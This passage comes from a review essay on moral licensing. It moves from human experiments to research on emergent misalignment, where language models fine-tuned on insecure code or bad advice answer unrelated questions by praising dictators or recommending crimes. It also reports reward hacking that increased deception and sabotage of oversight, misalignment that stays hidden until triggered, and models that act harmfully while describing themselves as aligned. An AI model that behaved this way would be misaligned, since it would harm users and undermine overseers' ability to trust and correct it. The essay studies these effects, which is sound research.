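List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, gave people a chance to cheat in a real job, which none of the preceding studies did. Ferguson and colleagues' uncorrected averages showed the most licensing when people had such a chance. List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and varied whether the firm supported a charitable cause. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. Workers received part of their pay in advance and could cheat by keeping it without doing the work, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. They didn't know they were in a study.

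The firm's charitable work led 24% more workers to shirk. For example, if 25 out of 100 would have shirked otherwise, the number would rise to about 31. An earlier version of the paper, a working paper covering more than 3,000 workers, reported an increase of 20%.

This is better evidence than the diary that something can make people behave worse when real money is at stake. But it is weaker evidence for moral licensing as defined here, because the employer did the good deed and the workers cheated. List and Momeni argue that the firm's generosity made the workers feel licensed, and they interpret their additional treatments as support. However, a person hired for one online task has only a loose tie to the firm, and credentials acquired by association seem to depend on closer relationships that people have chosen.

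Workers might also have thought that a firm with money to give away could afford the loss, or that a kind employer wouldn't punish them. Some may have resented that the money went to charity when it could have raised their pay. None of these reactions requires workers to feel more moral. A direct test would let some workers make the donation themselves and compare them with workers whose employer made it.

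### Explanations that need no moral process

Saving money can produce the same pattern as earning moral credits. Reimers and colleagues imagine two women who replace car trips with rides on an electric bicycle. One spends the money she saves on foreign travel. The other feels that she has done her part for the climate and chooses meat more often at lunch. Both add back some of the emissions they avoided, but only the second shows licensing. Researchers can separate the two effects by starting with a green act that saves no money, such as buying organic food at a higher price. In Singapore, the rent covered water, so shorter showers saved residents no money.

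Shifts in attention can also make one good habit seem to weaken another. Goette and Lim describe a 2023 study by Trachtman in which messages encouraging people to log their meals made them less likely to complete their meditation, and messages encouraging meditation made them less likely to log their meals. In another study, reminders about credit card payments led to more overdraft fees on checking accounts. People had probably just stopped watching their checking balance, since paying a credit card bill on time is unlikely to make anyone feel morally licensed to overdraw an account.

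Positive spillover can have simple explanations too. A household that runs its dishwasher less often saves both water and electricity, even if nobody has become more concerned about the environment. Jessoe and colleagues used simulated electricity data to estimate how much of their result could be explained by appliances that use both. This required assumptions about which appliances people owned and how they used them. Goette and Lim avoided the problem by measuring showers and air conditioning separately.

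In Singapore, residents who took shorter showers could have felt hot and turned on the air conditioning, which would have looked like licensing. Air conditioning use did not increase, which counts against both that effect and licensing.

The lasting reduction in Swiss heating may have more to do with thermostats keeping their settings than with a changed self-concept. Goetz and colleagues' results are consistent with households turning the thermostat down once, at the start of the heating season, and then leaving it alone, so one decision could save energy for months. Residents in Singapore couldn't set a temperature and had to buy cooling by the minute, so they faced a new decision each time they felt hot. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to see what Swiss households do the next time they have to choose a setting.

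## Language models fine-tuned on one kind of bad conduct

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It builds an answer by choosing a word, adding it to the text and calculating again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous collection of text. They can then fine-tune the model by training it on a much smaller set of examples. Each example usually pairs a request with an answer, and training changes the weights slightly to make that answer more probable.

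While a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. These vary with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers treat the activations at one stage of the calculation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, which changes its answers without changing its weights.

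In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model only on bad answers of one kind can make it behave badly far beyond answers of that kind.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that bad conduct learned in one area can spread to others, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of the answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans.

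Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well it fits human values, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

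In a control experiment, the users in the training data said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write nearly the same code, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

Bad advice can have the same effect as bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. A model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to get money.

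Wang's team got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Another language model had written the bad answers used for fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model might have copied the other model's general character from its wording. Copying is a less likely explanation for the reinforcement learning results, because a score carries much less information than a written answer.

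The effect appears more often in some models than in others. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models with publicly available weights on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. But Nadaf cites another 2026 study in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in publicly available models.

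### Training examples as evidence about a character

According to the persona account, bad conduct spreads from one kind to others because an answer suggests something about the character giving it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of this account for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *The Persona Selection Model*. Their version begins with pretraining. Suppose that in a story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict the next sentence, a model has to represent what David wants and what he is like. Pretraining on many such texts teaches the model to produce the words of many characters, or personas.

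Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant. On this account, that training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model can already produce, rather than building a new kind of mind.

Further fine-tuning can change the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't. After training on such code, the Assistant answers unrelated questions as this less trustworthy character.

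The model doesn't have to reason this out, because the same changes to its weights can make both insecure code and malicious answers more probable. The logic matches the earlier example of a woman who infers from her own acts whether she is caring, but can't infer this from an act her boss ordered. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both write insecure code for a security class, so the code is weak evidence of which one wrote it.

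The persona account also covers cases that don't involve bad conduct. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. Both behaviors would be natural for a character living in the nineteenth century. This result is hard to explain as damage to the model's safety training, because old bird names aren't unsafe.

However, researchers can easily find a character that fits a result once they have seen it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that training on it also causes misalignment. Odd taste in music isn't obviously a sign of malice. Perhaps people who announce such tastes online also tend to be provocative in other ways, but researchers could test that only by measuring which characters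 a model associates with an answer before fine-tuning it. Marks's team are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona account can explain.

### Characters in the activations

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, it should strengthen activation patterns that represented such characters before the training. Anthropic calls activation patterns that control a model's character traits "persona vectors".

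Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining and compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had become more active, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

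The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues report that it is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

Some of the 1,000 features searched might have caused misalignment simply because steering disturbs the model. Vetter and colleagues therefore compared features chosen for their meaning with features picked at random from the group that had changed most in fine-tuning. In three models, steering with the random features produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones.

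A few of the chosen features had much larger effects. In Gemma 3, a feature associated with attempts to make a chatbot abandon its rules produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. But about four in five of the chosen features caused no coherent misalignment. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 led to different kinds of bad answers: grandiose declarations, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. The evidence suggests that the models have several bad personas rather than a single one.

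Such characters also appeared by name in some models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, for giving incorrect advice. After this training, the steps referred more often to personas other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". This is weaker evidence than steering, because a model's text needn't describe the computation that produced it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models even act harmfully while describing themselves as aligned.

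Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. This fits the persona account, because if a small amount of evidence led the model to adopt a character, a little more might be enough to change it back. But any small change to the weights might be just as easy to undo, even if no persona were involved.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

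In the experiments so far, researchers looked for features that had changed after harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf, an independent researcher, instead identified relevant directions before fine-tuning, in a single 14-billion-parameter model. The model processed the same answers, word for word, under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations therefore came from the description of the speaker.

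Nadaf did this in four fields and kept the four main directions from each, which together span a small part, or subspace, of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. They shared a core that was partly about writing style, but about 82% of it lay outside the directions that distinguish styles.

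Removing a subspace means subtracting the part of the activations that lies inside it. If h is the list of activations and the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new activations are

h′ = h − VVᵀh

To add a direction v with strength α, Nadaf used

h′ = h + αv

The table shows how each intervention affected answers to questions outside the field of the training data.

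| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal; 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Adding it to a model without harmful fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% without it; no misalignment from a random direction |
| Removing it from the weight gradient during harmful fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

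The weight gradient determines how training changes each weight. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions made almost no difference, so training could apparently produce the same behavior through other weight changes. The comparison with the first row isn't exact, because the weight experiments trained fewer parts of the model.

The second row shows that the model could already produce misaligned answers before any harmful fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about how fine-tuning works. The direction came from comparing reckless speakers with cautious ones, so pushing the model toward recklessness was likely to produce reckless answers.

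The result in the first row is more informative but hard to interpret, because when Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior. The measure of that behavior fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned to give bad advice in one field, there was nothing to spread to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random comparison is also imperfect, because it removed the same number of dimensions but not necessarily the same amount of activity.

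When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model answered questions, misalignment fell by 36%. The remaining misalignment may arise through other mechanisms, or removing the subspace at this stage may be less effective.

Nadaf also repeated the security-class control but didn't find the original difference. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those fine-tuned on the class version. If anything, the difference reversed, which fits poorly with the persona account.

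As expected, the first step of training made misaligned answers more probable with the insecure version than with the class version for 69% of question groups. But this difference was only about 7% of the change that both versions caused, and ordinary harmless chat data had a stronger effect in the same direction than insecure code did.

Another test compared bad advice in several fields with the same amount in one. If training examples are evidence about character, the mixed advice should spread more, because bad advice about medicine, money, sports and code is less likely to have an innocent explanation than bad advice about just one of them. Training on all four fields produced misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for training on a single field, but chance could explain the difference (p = .15). Training on one pair of fields produced a higher rate, 41%,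 than training on all four. A measure based on the probabilities that the models assigned to prewritten misaligned answers supported the prediction, but one of its two comparisons reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probabilities of good answers.

### Reward hacking and permission

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Developers wouldn't normally fine-tune a model on deliberately flawed code, but they could reinforce reward hacking by accident.

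Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned reward hacking in realistic training tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, rather than for bullying someone.

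In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Their measure of misalignment covered malicious intentions and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

Inoculation prompting may also have an explanation that doesn't involve characters. Training on hacks that the request doesn't permit can make them more probable only by changing how the model responds to ordinary requests. If every training request includes permission, the model can instead learn to hack only when a request permits it, and its behavior elsewhere needn't change.

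Nadaf compared an inoculating instruction with a scrambled version of the same length. The meaningful instruction reduced the first training step's push toward misaligned answers about ten times as much as the scrambled one did, so its meaning mattered. That favors the persona account, but a single step is too short for a model to learn a link between permission and hacking. Nadaf didn't test whether the difference lasted until the end of training.

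If a model has learned such a link, it could misbehave again when a user's request resembles the training instructions. Nadaf cites a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common ways of preventing emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it. Developers should therefore test a model on requests like those used in training as well as on ordinary ones.

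### Whether the other characters survive

According to the persona account, fine-tuning changes which character the model plays, without necessarily damaging its ability to play others. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning also damages this ability.

In one experiment, models played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specialized in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

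The answers also became less consistent. When the insecure-code version of GPT-4o answered repeatedly, its ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question. This happened for only two combinations with the secure-code version and none with the original model. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

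Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the extreme answers. None of the four insecure-code models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a simple task with the same answer format.

The idea that fine-tuning selects a villain persona doesn't fully explain the insecure-code models either. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code models generally kept those ratings high when they weren't told to play a character.

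Costa and Vicente looked for a matching change in one model's activations, using descriptions of 1,000 characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the differences between the characters spanned about 10% fewer effective dimensions at the last stage of processing. This loss was about seven percentage points greater than after fine-tuning on secure code, but the gap averaged over all stages was only about half a point. The behavioral evidence that models lose some of their ability to distinguish characters is stronger. A model could also undergo both changes, so that it speaks as a worse character by default and is less able to play the others.

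### Human-written text and the role of format

If misaligned characters come from pretraining, human-written text about them might be enough to elicit them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the features that had caused misalignment. Many described villains, domination or manipulation, and others were sarcastic blog posts on many different subjects.

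They turned up to 1,000 of these pages into pairs of requests and answers, keeping the original content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. They also had a language model write new pairs inspired by the same pages. After fine-tuning on these pairs, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. When the new pairs were inspired by random pages, 4.0% of the same model's answers were misaligned, so both the subject of the pages and the way the examples were written affected the results.

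The persona account can accommodate this. A newly written answer can show the Assistant itself giving harmful advice, while a web page about a villain doesn't show an assistant acting like one, even when the page appears as an answer to a request. But Vetter's team couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or some feature of machine-written language made the difference. To find out, they would need people to write harmful answers to the same requests. For now, most of the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from models that were trained on text written by language models or rewarded for their own answers.

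### Explanations based on optimization

Emergent misalignment may also depend on which changes training makes most easily. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. To give harmful answers only about medicine, a model must learn both to give them and to limit them to medical questions. If every training example is medical, a model that gives harmful answers on every subject fits the examples just as well, so training doesn't correct it.

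Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to prevent this spread by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the narrow data at least as well and was also better aligned on other questions. This suggests that the spread doesn't depend on one particular training schedule, although another method might still contain it.

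This explanation is compatible with the persona account. Broad harmfulness may be easy to learn because the model already has a compact representation of harmful speakers from pretraining. Optimization would then explain why fine-tuning uses that representation.

The spread could instead be a side effect of using the same weights for many tasks. Changes that help a model give bad medical advice could alter its other answers even if it never represented a bad character. Nadaf found some support for this: training on harmless data from four fields raised the probability models gave to prewritten misaligned answers almost as much as training on bad data did. But when the models wrote their own answers, 1% were misaligned after the harmless data, compared with 27% after the bad data, so general disturbance from fine-tuning can't explain the harmful behavior itself.

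In the most developed alternative, Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads according to how similar a new question is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations for the training requests and measured how far 822 test questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. More distant questions got less evil answers, with a mean correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

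Distance probably predicts the score of a single answer less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li's team averaged the scores of up to 20 questions with similar distances, and they reported the correlation from the stage of processing where it was strongest. If −0.73 is the correlation between those averages, and random variation in the scores is independent, a correlation of about −0.23 for individual questions could produce it. A correlation that weak could still help researchers decide which kinds of questions to test.

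Li's team found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment on average when it was rewritten as code instead of advice. The direction associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code also barely resembled the one in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas subtracting the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

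Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models changed in very similar ways, but all three were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. Li's team also found similar directions in models trained on advice. Together, the results suggest that models trained on data in similar formats change in similar ways, and cast doubt on whether all forms of emergent misalignment share one direction.

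Li and colleagues also told four models that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning to act evil. On average, distance didn't predict how evil their answers were, and they conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil persona. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same after the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

These results are evidence against the idea that the model takes on one character that behaves the same way everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the idea that training shifts the probabilities of many characters, because that shift could be strongest for questions similar to the training data. But the account doesn't specify how the shift should weaken as questions become less similar, whereas Li's method lets researchers predict this before fine-tuning.

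Similarity to the training requests may predict where harmful behavior will appear, but it can't by itself explain why only harmful answers cause it to spread. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, both datasets used the same requests, one with correct answers and the other with incorrect ones. Any test question was therefore equally similar to the requests in both datasets, but only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment.

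Mentioning the security class changes the request and could also change its distance from the test questions, so that control doesn't show whether distance or the persona account explains the spread. Researchers could test this with two sets of requests for the same insecure code, both equally far from the test questions, where one set gives an innocent reason for the flaws and the other mentions something irrelevant. If distance explains the spread, both sets should cause the same amount of misalignment, but if the persona account is right, the set with the innocent reason should cause less.

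## Past acts and self-description in language models, compared with human self-concept

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using hundreds or thousands of examples, whereas the two-step experiments with people begin with a single act. A closer parallel is to add one past act to the text the model reads before it makes a choice, without changing its weights. Researchers have also tested whether a model that writes an essay then agrees with it, and whether models trained to behave badly describe themselves as bad.

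### One past act in the prompt

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested eight small models (1 to 9 billion parameters) with publicly available weights. Each prompt gave the model a character to play, such as Alex, and described one thing the character had done, then a decision the character faced. In one example, a utility company has mistakenly credited Alex with €30, and Alex can return all, half or none of it.

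The past acts came from a collection of everyday behavior that human raters had judged good, neutral (such as "having an opinion") or bad. La Cava and Tagarelli created the decisions separately, so the past act wasn't directly related to the choice. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, and rotated the option labels so that a preference for one letter couldn't affect the result.

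The table shows how much a good or bad history changed the probability of the most moral option, in percentage points, compared with a neutral history. 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | After a good act | After a bad act | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 (2.6 to 17.8) | −5.6 (−13.8 to 1.5) | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 (0.9 to 7.6) | −1.0 (−4.0 to 1.7) | 5.1 |
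| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 (−2.0 to 10.1) | −0.5 (−7.0 to 5.6) | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 (1.2 to 5.7) | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.1) | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 (0.1 to 6.6) | −2.2 (−6.2 to 2.0) | 5.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | +0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.4) | −1.5 (−3.3 to 0.0) | 2.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) | 0.1 |

A good history raised the probability of the moral option in all eight models, and reliably in five. This is positive consistency. Bad histories made no reliable difference by this measure. The largest gap between good and bad histories was 15.4 points (interval 6.8 to 24.6), in Gemma 2 9B, and nearly two-thirds of it came from the good histories.

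None of the models showed licensing, although Qwen's interval does not rule out an effect of up to two points. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral's response to bad histories as similar to compensation, but its interval includes zero. When they put three past acts in one prompt, five models became steadily more likely to make moral choices as the number of good acts rose. Adding bad acts usually had little effect, though the researchers again reported compensation in Ministral, and this time also in Qwen.

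The models may have responded to the pleasant tone of a good history rather than to the information about Alex. To test this, La Cava and Tagarelli replaced the good deed with a favorable event unrelated to morality in one version, and attributed the deed to somebody else in another. In Gemma 2 9B, Alex's own good deed multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 2.8, compared with about 1.8 for another person's good deed and about 1.5 for a favorable event.

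In four of the eight models, attributing the deed to someone else reliably weakened its effect. In three of those four, the other person's deed still had a reliable effect, between 56% and 67% as large as that of the character's own. Moral histories had a reliably larger effect than favorable events in only two models, though the estimated effect was larger in all eight. So the models' choices probably depended partly on who had done what, and partly on a looser association between one good thing and another.

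People may be less open to that kind of association. In the cheating study by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan, remembering other people's moral or immoral behavior didn't have the effect that remembering one's own did.

Even the part of the effect that depends on Alex may not arise the way it would in a person. In the earlier example of caring and other types of people, an observer who saw the woman help once should think her more likely to help again, even if helping did not change her. A language model learns to predict text about people, and in most texts, as in life, people who have done one good thing are more likely to do another. The model could therefore show positive consistency just by treating Alex's past as evidence of what Alex is like.

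Random assignment removes this kind of evidence from experiments with people. La Cava and Tagarelli also assigned the histories at random, but the prompt presented each one as something Alex had done, so it still gave the model information about Alex. They could test whether the effect comes from inferring character by adding that Alex's employer had ordered the good deed. If it does, the effect should shrink.

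### A direction for past good deeds

La Cava and Tagarelli also looked for the effect in the models' activations. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with good histories and prompts with neutral ones, and used the result as a steering direction. At a standard strength, adding this direction to the activations for neutral-history prompts raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. Fourteen of the 16 changes were reliable. In seven of the eight models, steering raised moral choices more than including a good deed in the prompt did.

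Reading about a bad deed mostly didn't make selfish choices more likely, but steering the models by subtracting the direction did, which suggests that they were able to choose badly. Perhaps everyday bad deeds are too mild to reveal much about a character, or developers have trained the models to resist bad examples.

These results don't establish that the models normally use this direction when they read about a past act. La Cava and Tagarelli intervened at the places that gave the most control in tests, which need not be where the history normally has its effect. In OLMo 2 7B, activations along the direction were higher after a good history than after a neutral one for 75% of the test pairs, but the good history barely changed the model's choices. Similarly, Gorassini and Olson found that people's ratings of their own helpfulness changed without reliably changing what they agreed to do.

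In 14 of 16 comparisons, the direction had a larger effect than a matching direction derived from favorable events, so it represents more than favorable events. A stricter test would compare it with a direction derived from other people's good deeds. If that direction worked just as well, the original would represent goodness in general rather than the character's own record.

### An essay about Putin

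Reading about an act differs from performing one, but a model can write something and then answer questions about it in the same conversation. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to adapt the essay-writing experiments on cognitive dissonance.

In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. It rated Putin on four seven-point scales, and its ratings were more favorable after it had praised him and less favorable after it had criticized him.

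The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether the model had a choice. In some prompts, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told that it could choose |
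|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticizing Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative Putin essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it was offered a choice, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come just from having a positive or negative essay in the conversation. They had predicted that choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. Because choice widened the gap, they concluded that GPT-4o has some functional analog of a human self. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels dissonance.

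They also checked whether choice had an effect because it led the model to write better essays, which then swayed it. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for those ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as enormous by human standards, with d between about 1.4 and 2.7 relative to the control essays. That comparison is misleading because the standard deviation in an experiment with people reflects how much their opinions differ, while here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it repeats the same task. A half-point shift on a seven-point scale would give d = 0.33 if opinions had a standard deviation of 1.5, but d = 2 if repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.25.

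Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, but in half of the conditions the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The model's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Cummins and colleagues argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because both are part of the text it uses to compute the next word.

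This is good evidence that the main effect doesn't require the model to have performed an act. It doesn't explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay, not whether the model could choose. On choice, they point out that small changes in a prompt's wording often change a model's answers considerably. The two kinds of prompt differed in more than freedom, since one gave a polite reason for the request and the other made a demand. Researchers could separate the effect of choice from that of wording by testing several versions of each prompt, including polite orders and blunt offers of a choice.

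Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had only ever claimed mimicry of human dissonance, and that their new data invalidate the evidence against them.

A tendency to please the user could also explain some of the result. Someone who asks for an essay praising Putin may seem to like him, so a model trained to be agreeable might rate him higher. Telling the model to give its true opinion was meant to prevent this, but it may not have worked. An essay supplied by the user would give the same impression, so the experiments by Cummins and colleagues don't rule out this explanation.

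GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice is also surprising because dissonance theory predicts this effect in people, yet people in the 39-laboratory replication did not show it. The model's training text presumably includes many accounts of dissonance experiments, and many stories in which characters stand by what they have freely said. It could have learned the pattern from either. Lehr and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that human language must carry enough information about cognitive consistency for a model to acquire it.

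The effect may not be general either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) repeated three classic attitude-change experiments with participants simulated by a language model, including Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment in which students were paid to praise a dull task. Participants whose instructions included a psychological theory could reproduce attitude change. A minimal version without a theory showed no change in any condition. The tasks and set-up differed from those of Lehr and colleagues, so the studies don't directly conflict, but a model apparently doesn't show dissonance effects in every setting where people are supposed to.

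Newer models may also respond differently from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In an experiment on moral reasoning, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared inserted text framed as the model's memory with text framed as an instruction. Older models committed to the text more often when it was framed as a memory, while newer models largely showed the reverse. A model that gives less weight to such memories might also be less affected by past acts attributed to it.

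### Whether self-description follows conduct

To look for something like self-perception in models, researchers fine-tune them on bad conduct and ask them to describe themselves.

Weckauff and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which models' self-descriptions did follow their behavior. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models could report tendencies that their training examples demonstrated but never named. In 2026, Vaugrante and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, and that these ratings shifted again when further training improved the models' behavior.

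Weckauff's team found that this depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad output and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. They then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Picked the misaligned system |
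|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions trained on bad legal and security advice were about as harmful as those trained on bad medical advice, or more harmful, but they picked the aligned system every time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less clearly.

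In another test, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

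Much like the choice between two systems, this second test shows which kind of answer a model associates with itself, so it is less independent than it appears. Every pair contained a harmful answer and a harmless one, which means a model that always picked the harmful answer would seem to recognize its own harmful writing and disown its own harmless writing. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize what it wrote.

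The models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). Even the versions that picked the aligned system scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Weckauff and colleagues interpret this as a partial shift in self-description. Noisier answers could also raise the scores, because a model that answered at random would score about 0.5.

Costa and Vicente give some reason to worry about rating scales. The extreme and inconsistent answers they found on moral questions also appeared when GPT-4o's characters answered a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale for 27% of its answers after fine-tuning on secure code and for 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

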